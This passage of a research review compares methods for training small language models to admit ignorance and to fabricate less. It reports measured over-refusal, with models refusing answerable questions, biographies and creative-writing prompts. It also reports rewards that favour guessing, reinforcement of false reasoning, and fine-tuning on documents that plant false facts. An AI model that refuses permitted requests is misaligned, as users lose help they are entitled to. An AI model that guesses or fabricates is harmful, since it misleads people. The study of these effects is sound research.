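Recall Rewrite had the largest effect. The published percentages imply that the number of false claims in the biographies fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The biographies the model did write contained about 10 supported claims each, as before, and about 8 false ones instead of 18. Part of that improvement came from the model mostly declining to write about people about whom the ordinary version fabricated claims.

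Alibaba's own tuned model refused nearly half of the biography requests, whereas Kazei found that Qwen3-4B refused only 1.6% of PopQA questions. Becker and colleagues tested the Instruct-2507 release, and Kazei may have used a different one. A request for a whole biography may also prompt more refusals than a short question about a single fact.

### Why Recall Rewrite refuses most

When removing the unknown claims left too little of a human answer, GPT-5 mini replaced the answer with a refusal. This happened in 302 of 3,467 training examples. In one, a user quoted a line from a song and asked for its title. The human answer correctly named the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but Qwen3 4B named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so GPT-5 mini replaced the answer with a statement that the information was insufficient. The data thus pairs refusals with questions Qwen3 4B cannot answer, an approach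 that worked for Kang and colleagues.

Becker and colleagues also trained a version of Recall Rewrite with only 100 refusals in the data. It refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT_cut's share. Most of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore depends on the refusals in its training data.

Results on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with questions about invented concepts or false premises, show the drawback that models also refuse some answerable questions. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the share of answerable questions refused, given in the last column, can be calculated from precision and recall.

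| Subtask | Training answers | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Answerable questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | Original | 79.0 | 43.9 | 12 |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 71.4 | 66.3 | 27 |
| RefuNQ (invented nouns) | Original | 67.7 | 50.7 | 24 |
| RefuNQ (invented nouns) | Recall Rewrite | 62.6 | 79.1 | 47 |
| FalseQA (false premises) | Original | 83.1 | 56.6 | 12 |
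| FalseQA (false premises) | Recall Rewrite | 74.0 | 64.1 | 23 |

Recall Rewrite mostly made the model more cautious in general. Refusals rose by 22 points on invented concepts, but they also rose by 15 points on the matching answerable questions, so only about 7 points of the increase are specific to invented concepts. In RefuNQ, the difference is about 5 points, and in FalseQA, refusals rose more on the answerable questions. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were creative-writing tasks.

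The version trained on the original answers refused 44% of the questions about invented concepts but only 4 of 500 requests for biographies. Testing only with invented concepts would have made the model look far more cautious about obscure real people than it was.

### Training answers with only known facts

The methods differ in several ways, so Becker and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly. They trained Qwen3 4B on 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, keeping the prompts the same and varying only which factual claims remained in the answers.

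| Known share of the factual claims in training | WildHalu: supported claims (%) | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported claims (%) | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7 | 97 | 51.8 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7 | 45 | 39.5 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0 | 22 | 39.1 | 4 |

Unknown facts in the training answers account for only part of the fabrication. When every factual claim in those answers counted as known, about 15% of the generated claims on WildHalu and 48% of those in the biographies were still false, compared with 21% and 61% when every factual claim in the training answers was unknown.

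The change in refusals is more striking. All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but the one whose other answers contained only known facts refused to write 214 biographies, while the one whose other answers contained only unknown facts refused 4. Kang and colleagues' account explains this well. If the other answers contain only known facts, the model learns only to refuse when material is unfamiliar. If they are full of unknown facts, most of its examples with unfamiliar material contain a specific claim, so it learns to make one.

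This also suggests that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues mention Kaplan and colleagues' (2026) view that fine-tuning causes fabrication by interfering with stored facts. Interference could explain why a model gets more facts wrong, but it doesn't readily explain why the same number of refusals in the training data has so little effect when the other answers contain unknown facts.

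Training on answers with half of their claims unknown to the model did about as much harm as training on answers with all of them unknown, whereas the effect in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment was linear. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the answers with only known facts averaged 16.5 claims and those with only unknown facts averaged 12.6. It also covers a single base model and data set.

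Some of the remaining fabrication may come from claims that the recall test wrongly accepted. A stricter test required both answers to support the claim on at least three of the five questions. With 100 refusals in the data, this raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 43.9% to 49.8%. The test also wrongly rejects some claims. For example, it rejected the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 because the model named the wrong city three times, although it gave the right year nine times out of ten. But even a perfect test would probably leave many fabrications, because base models state specific details about unfamiliar names before any fine-tuning, and training only on known facts doesn't teach them to stop.

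Later stages of training can also add refusals. The published versions of Olmo 3 7B refused 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after DPO, and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. This is more direct evidence about named people than AbstentionBench provides for Tülu 3, and it also points to preference training as the stage where refusals increased.

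### False statements that earn a reward

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce fabrications. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. If that answer is right, training makes the whole reply more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing that the mountain is in Arizona.

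Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models remember such statements. They trained six models, four of them small, on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and the same number from QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and stories. For QuALITY, they first trained base models on the texts. GPT-4.1 mini then picked out false statements from replies with correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of four options.

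Models chose their own false statements 4.83 percentage points more often, on average, after the training step that rewarded those statements. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training data. In the four small models alone, the average increases were about 5.1 and 0.1 points, respectively. The two sets of statements came from different questions, so training on the questions themselves could explain some of the gap. Comparing rewarded and unrewarded statements about the same question would rule this out.

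Retracting a false statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference to how well the model remembered it. The effect was strongest for hard questions, possibly because of how the training method weights replies. It subtracts the average reward for the question from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. A correct reply gets a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one of eight, but about 0.6 if six are correct. A lucky guess about an obscure fact and any false statements that came before it therefore have a large effect on the model.

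The models also rejected these false statements less often after the reward. When "None of the above" replaced one of the options and was correct, they chose it 7.23 points less often. For the small models, the average drop was about 6.2 points. But choosing from a list differs from answering freely, and results for false statements from outside the training data did not change consistently. The experiment shows that models memorise particular fabrications, but it does not show that they become more likely to fabricate about new names.

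### Documents that assert false facts

Training on false text can also affect whether a model distinguishes real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of 25 false facts, such as "New York City is the capital of Canada." They trained each copy on 10,000 documents written as though its fact were true.

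They then used the cloze test of Nutter and colleagues, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to "real" and "fictional" after a name. The names included 24 real entities and invented ones such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. The fine-tuned models separated real from invented entities less well than the original model did. Nutter and colleagues found a similar drop in the larger Qwen3-14B.

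Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about 1,025 facts, stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. This model kept most of the original model's ability to tell real from invented entities. Stating the fact first may have let the model treat the document's claims as depending on the prompt, without changing what it generally treats as real. But the training data also included documents about true facts, as well as ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, and these could also have helped preserve the ability.

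The damage to the models trained on a single fact suggests another way that fine-tuning could increase fabrication. Training on many documents that assert something false can weaken a model's ability to tell that a name is invented, whereas unknown facts in training answers seem to change what it does with an unfamiliar name. However, a lower cloze score does not necessarily mean more fabrication in ordinary replies.

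## Training small models to admit ignorance

Keeping unknown facts out of the training answers removes one cause of fabrication, but it does little to train a model to say "I don't know". In Becker and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement on biographies depended on the refusals in their data. Other researchers have built training sets and reward schemes around refusals. These differ in which questions they pair with an admission of ignorance, and that choice affects which questions the model later refuses to answer.

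### Marking the questions a model gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues introduced an early method of this type, R-Tuning, in 2023. The base model answers every training question once, and a question counts as certain if the answer matches the reference and uncertain if it doesn't. Each training example then contains the question, the reference answer, and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure it answered from its own knowledge. It ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. Meta's factuality training for Llama 3 also sorts questions by the model's own answers.

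The uncertain examples still contain the correct answer, which the model did not give on its own. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that such examples encourage guessing. If asked when Storyhouse opened, an R-tuned model might therefore make up a year and then add that it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the answer with the expression of uncertainty.

The R-Tuning paper reports average precision, a score that is high if a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. It compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning in OpenLLaMA 3B and LLaMA 7B on two question sets, each covering familiar and new subject areas. R-Tuning was ahead by less than one point in five of the eight comparisons. In the other three, the differences were +2.3, −1.3 and −3.5 points. In LLaMA 13B, which is too large to count as small here, R-Tuning led by 10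 to 17 points in three of the four comparisons.

Sorting by a single answer has a weakness, because one lucky guess makes a question count as certain. A second version of R-Tuning instead samples ten answers and computes their entropy:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the ten samples that give answer a. u is 0 if all ten agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. This version marks the half of the questions with the highest u as uncertain. It needs no answer key and generally scored higher, but it treats a consistent wrong guess as knowledge, and the guesses that Saynova and colleagues traced to the form of a name are often consistent.

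A later comparison raises doubts about the value of R-Tuning. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, counting "I am unsure" as abstaining. For comparison, they used the same models without R-Tuning and withheld the answers on which repeated samples disagreed most, so that both methods answered the same share of questions. Averaged over three question sets, 29.0% of the R-tuned models' answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% without R-Tuning.

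### Questions about things that do not exist

R-Tuning has to sort the questions again for every new model. Questions about invented things don't need sorting, because no model can know the answers. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) introduces HypoTermInstruct, a training set built from such questions.

Each question about an invented term also contains a real one. For example, one question is how negative publicity, a real concept, affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux", which is invented. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel searched for every invented term with Google, Bing and Brave and in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. They also checked variants with hyphens or a different word order. Of 909 terms from an earlier version, 676 remained.

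GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the example answers. Their instructions described the real term and stated that the model had no information about the invented one. An answer was included only if it mentioned both terms, admitted ignorance of the invented one and did not deny that the real one exists. The data contains 31,487 answers to 11,151 questions, and some of the questions contain only real terms.

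Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested the HypoTermInstruct data by fine-tuning the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with LoRA. Each control run used 68,856 examples from seven general instruction sets. The run paired with it used the same number of examples, but 8,961 of them (13%) came from HypoTermInstruct. They trained one pair for each of 100 random training settings per starting model, for a total of 400 pairs, or 800 runs.

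Both runs in a pair use instruction tuning and differ only in the content of the data, so comparing them can isolate the effect of including admissions of ignorance. Comparing released models cannot isolate that effect.

The HypoTerm score comes from applying the same three checks to the trained models' answers on two topics absent from the training data. The test is strict, and 15 models without this training scored between 0.32% (Gemma 3 1B) and 20.66% (Llama 3.1 405B). The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with human labels on 97.2% of 400 answers. The table gives the median difference between the runs with and without HypoTermInstruct. FactScore measures the share of supported claims in biographies, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

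| Starting model | HypoTerm score (%) | FactScore (%) | MMLU (%) | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The gains in the first two columns are all statistically significant. The losses on MMLU are significant only for Llama instruct and Gemma base.

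The gains on biographies are small, whereas Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims by about 20 points. The two studies used different models and methods, but the contrast suggests that learning to question invented concepts does little to improve answers about real people.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel chose a pair of biographies of the singer Liam Payne because their scores differed most, so the pair is far from typical. The control model made 49 claims, about 10% of them supported, and falsely said he had acted in a *Hunger Games* film. The model trained to admit ignorance made only 12 claims, 83% of them supported.

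### Why Gemma gained so much more than Llama

The HypoTerm gains range from 0.19% to 25.91%, and nearly all of that variation is between the two model families. Within each family, the instruct version gained only about 1 point more than the base version. Earlier post-training therefore did not stop the models from learning this behaviour or make the extra data redundant. The paper's text gives different medians, 2.2% for Llama and 26.5% for Gemma, but the gap between the families is similar.

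Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel looked for the cause in the weights LoRA added. In Gemma, the runs with and without HypoTermInstruct differed mainly in the part of the attention module that produces its output, while in Llama they differed in nearly all the modules. They suggest that Gemma learned a compact check near the output, while Llama had to change its processing throughout and had too few added weights to do so fully. If so, Llama should gain more when LoRA adds more weights. The 100 settings varied the number of added weights, so the existing runs could test this explanation.

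The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, could also matter. It ranged from 0.0000005 to 0.0005, and about half of the runs used a rate below 0.000016. Rates this low may barely change a model trained with LoRA. If Llama needs a higher rate than Gemma to learn the behaviour, more than half of its runs could show almost no gain while the rest show a large one, and its median gain would be close to zero.

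Part of Gemma's gain may also come from longer, more complete answers rather than more honest ones. An answer that leaves out either term fails the HypoTerm test, and Gemma's answers to these questions became 42% to 49% longer, while the length of Llama's hardly changed. On questions with only real terms, the share of Gemma's answers that ignored the terms fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

### The cost on real terms and harmful requests

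Explicit refusals on real terms rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points for Llama and by 1.4 to 1.8 points for Gemma. Gemma's increase is small compared with its gain of 25 points on invented terms. But a real term like "publicity" is familiar to any model, so the questions do not measure how often the trained models refuse to discuss obscure things that exist. Invented terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" also have a recognisable style, and a model could learn to refuse based on that style rather than on whether it has information about the term.

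The safety score fell significantly in the base models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel think the data teaches a model to be as helpful as possible whenever it is certain, and a model is usually certain about harmful topics. The instruct versions had already learned to refuse unsafe requests, and their scores fell less, by amounts that were not significant.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel found that the trained models' internal direction for recognising invented terms was almost perpendicular to their direction for recognising harmful requests, with an average cosine of about 0.02 or less. Itai et al. and Son et al. found more overlap, but they compared directions for refusing. A model can represent invented terms and harmful requests separately even if both lead to similar refusals.

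### When a guess costs nothing

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of refusals, while reinforcement learning depends on how refusals are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show why this scoring rewards guessing. Model A never fabricates and answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Model B is the same, except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B outscores A because some of its guesses are right and it loses no points for the wrong ones.

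In their view, a few extra tests for hallucination cannot correct this as long as the main benchmarks favour model B, so they propose changing how those benchmarks are scored. They also show that permission to abstain may not be enough. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

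A reinforcement learning method called TruthRL applies a penalty for errors. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, which the developers choose. By the same kind of calculation as for Kang and colleagues' rewards, a model with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average by answering. This exceeds r only if

p > (1 + r)/2.

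With r = 0, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The table uses a question about a birthplace to compare this rule with the usual scoring. The probabilities are made up, except that no answer about an invented person can be right.

| Person | Chance of being right | Usual scoring: guess | Usual scoring: abstain | Penalty, r = 0: guess | Penalty, r = 0: abstain |
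|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, with a fairly reliable memory | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Obscure, with a weak clue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under the usual scoring, fabricating an answer about the invented person earns nothing, and neither does abstaining. But the same scoring rewards guessing about obscure real people, so a model that cannot tell real people from invented ones will guess about both. If wrong answers are penalized, abstaining scores better than guessing about the invented person whenever r, the reward for abstaining, is above −1. For a real person, r determines how strong a clue the model needs before it answers.

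### Rewards that barely control the refusal rate

The models did not follow the threshold closely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate models with different values of r and counted how many test questions each one answered. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which all contain questions about real things.

| r | Threshold for answering | Natural Questions: answered (%) | PopQA: answered (%) | TriviaQA: answered (%) |
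|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 51.7 | 19.5 | 73.9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.6 | 19.7 | 72.7 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 47.0 | 23.2 | 72.7 |

Tripling the threshold hardly changed how often the model answered, and on PopQA it answered slightly more often. It also gave answers that the rule would forbid. At a threshold of 0.75, no more than a quarter of its answers should be wrong on average, but 37.7% were wrong on Natural Questions.

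When the reward for abstaining (r) was −1, the same as for an error, the models answered almost everything. At r = −0.9, the answer rate dropped abruptly, although answering still had a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct was above 0.05.

The training method may explain the jump. It compares five replies to each question and scales their rewards in the way that gave rare correct answers a large weight in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments. If the five replies contain only errors and abstentions, this scaling cancels out the size of the gap between the two rewards, so training reinforces abstaining as strongly at r = −0.9 as at r = +0.5. This would apply to most questions about very obscure people and all questions about invented ones. If all five replies are errors, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so this method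 cannot teach refusals to a model that never produces any.

With r = 0, an average of 84.3% of the questions the trained models abstained on were ones they had answered wrongly before training. The other 16% or so were over-refusals by that measure. Withholding the original models' least consistent answers did about as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL still produced fewer errors than this simpler method, mostly because it also improved the models' answers.

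Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and left the decision to abstain to a separate probe. This reduced the share of wrong answers by an average of 1.5 points at the same answer rates as TruthRL. Users can adjust the probe's threshold after training, but the model still writes the fabrications, and only software that runs the probe will hide them.

A small positive reward for refusing can also have a strong effect. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error, so answering scores higher on average than refusing if the chance of being right exceeds 10%. They trained Qwen3 4B and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B, and also rewarded long answers in which every claim was supported. The last column for each question set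 gives the remaining replies, which are presumably almost all refusals.

| Model | TriviaQA: correct (%) | TriviaQA: wrong (%) | TriviaQA: rest (%) | SimpleQA: correct (%) | SimpleQA: wrong (%) | SimpleQA: rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before | 33.7 | 65.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 70.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B after | 41.2 | 18.8 | 40.0 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| MiMo 7B before | 36.5 | 61.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 51.1 | 47.0 |
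| MiMo 7B after | 43.3 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 85.7 |

SimpleQA is very hard for models of this size. Before the training, Qwen3 correctly answered less than 4% of the questions it attempted, well below the threshold, so its best policy was to refuse nearly everything. After the training, Qwen3 lost about three-quarters of its few correct answers, while MiMo kept its own. On TriviaQA, both models gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones, but this was the easier test because the training data included TriviaQA questions.

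The models learned to refuse before they learned to answer better. In MiMo's run, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while most of the increase in correct answers came later. After training, Qwen3 4B also refused about 30% of biography requests and MiMo about 20%, although the rewards for refusing applied to short questions.

### Abstain-R1 and the penalty for refusing

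Zhai and colleagues used a different reward for Abstain-R1, which they built from the tuned model Qwen 2.5 3B. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 worked answers, some of which include "I don't know" and an explanation of what is missing. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which had no answer. In one illustration, the task is to find x² + y, but y is never defined.

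Besides a point for the correct format, the reward depends on whether the question has an answer:

| Reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | +0.3 |

Under this reward, a model that cannot recall an obscure fact scores higher by guessing (0) than by admitting ignorance (−1). It encourages the model to recognise questions that have no answer, which could help with invented names, but it discourages refusals about real but obscure entities.

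Zhai and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions, which include missing information, false premises and matters nobody can know.

| Version of Qwen 2.5 3B | Refused, no answer exists (%) | Refused, answer exists (%) | Correct, answer exists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| With five worked examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
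| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for refusing | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Abstain-R1, trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 |

The original model refused 18.8% of answerable questions but only 9.4% of unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1 raised the refusal rate to 68.1% on unanswerable questions and only to 20.4% on answerable ones. Without the penalty, refusal rates were 14 points higher on unanswerable questions and 16 points higher on answerable ones, so the refusals it prevented were no better than indiscriminate.

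Abstain-R1 compares less favourably with the model in the last row, which had the same training but without unanswerable questions. That model refused almost no answerable questions and got 67.5% of them right. Abstain-R1 refused about 20 percentage points more of them and answered 10 points fewer correctly.

Five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the 59-point gain without any training. The gain was also measured on questions from the same collections as the fine-tuning data. On two benchmarks that Zhai and colleagues kept out of the training, refusals on unanswerable questions rose by about 10 points (from 30.0% to 40.1%) and 9 points (from 82.3% to 91.4%). None of these tests is mainly about unfamiliar names.

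### Fabrications that refusal training misses

A model can also fabricate facts about someone it knows well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of fabrication. If a model answers that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, her name has contributed almost nothing to the answer. If it answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it has used a real association between Obama and Chicago to give the wrong birthplace.

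To distinguish fabrications built on an association from those without one, the researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences about facts from Wikidata and blocked attention to the subject's name. They counted a fabrication as built on an association if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 fabrications built on an association and 7,381 fabrications without one. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of the answers were fabrications without an association and 1% were fabrications with one. Among the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%.

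They then replaced 1,000 fabrications of one kind with refusals and fine-tuned the model on those refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The table shows how often the model refused 200 new questions of each type.

| Refusals in training | Fabrications without an association: refused (%) | Fabrications built on associations: refused (%) | Correct answers: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On fabrications without an association | 82 | 28 | 29.5 |
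| On fabrications built on associations | 23.5 | 33 | No figure in the text |

The first model learned to refuse when a name was largely unfamiliar to it. It refused no more often when it would otherwise have fabricated an answer from associations than when it would have answered correctly, so it had not learned to tell these cases apart. Training directly on such fabrications raised the refusal rate in these cases to only 33%.

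The model's internal states explain why. A probe on the last token distinguished correct answers from fabrications with an AUROC of 0.93 when the fabrications were not based on associations with the subject, but only 0.69 when they were. When the model recalls Chicago for Obama, its internal state is much the same whether or not Chicago is the right answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers could have a similar cause.

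The trained model refused 29.5% of the sentences it would otherwise have answered correctly, the highest over-refusal rate in these experiments for facts a model demonstrably had. If we apply the three refusal rates to all 12,293 sentences, the model would refuse about 7,480, including 1,030 it would otherwise have answered correctly. It would still give about 2,470 correct answers and 2,340 wrong ones. The share of its answers that are correct would rise from 29% to 51%.

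This training should mostly work for invented names, since a model has no facts to associate with them. A possible exception is a name that itself suggests an answer, such as Ha Songmin, for whom Llama 2 7B predicted South Korean citizenship. Cheang and colleagues did not test invented names, so it is unknown whether a model would treat such a guess like a real association.

### Refusals that depend on permission

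Learned refusals can also depend on the prompt. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The training rewards could explain this. If the model never refused during training unless a prompt told it to, it could not earn the reward for refusing on other prompts, so it would learn to refuse only when it had permission. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recommend that developers put the permission in the finished product's system prompt.

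HypoTermInstruct teaches models to refuse without being told that they can admit ignorance, because its training questions don't mention that option. Gemma's gains therefore occurred on ordinary questions. The model that Wang and colleagues trained would probably treat nearly every invented name in HalluLens as real, since the prompts there don't mention the option either. But it might refuse many of the same names if Li and Shi's instruction to reply "unknown" came before the prompts.
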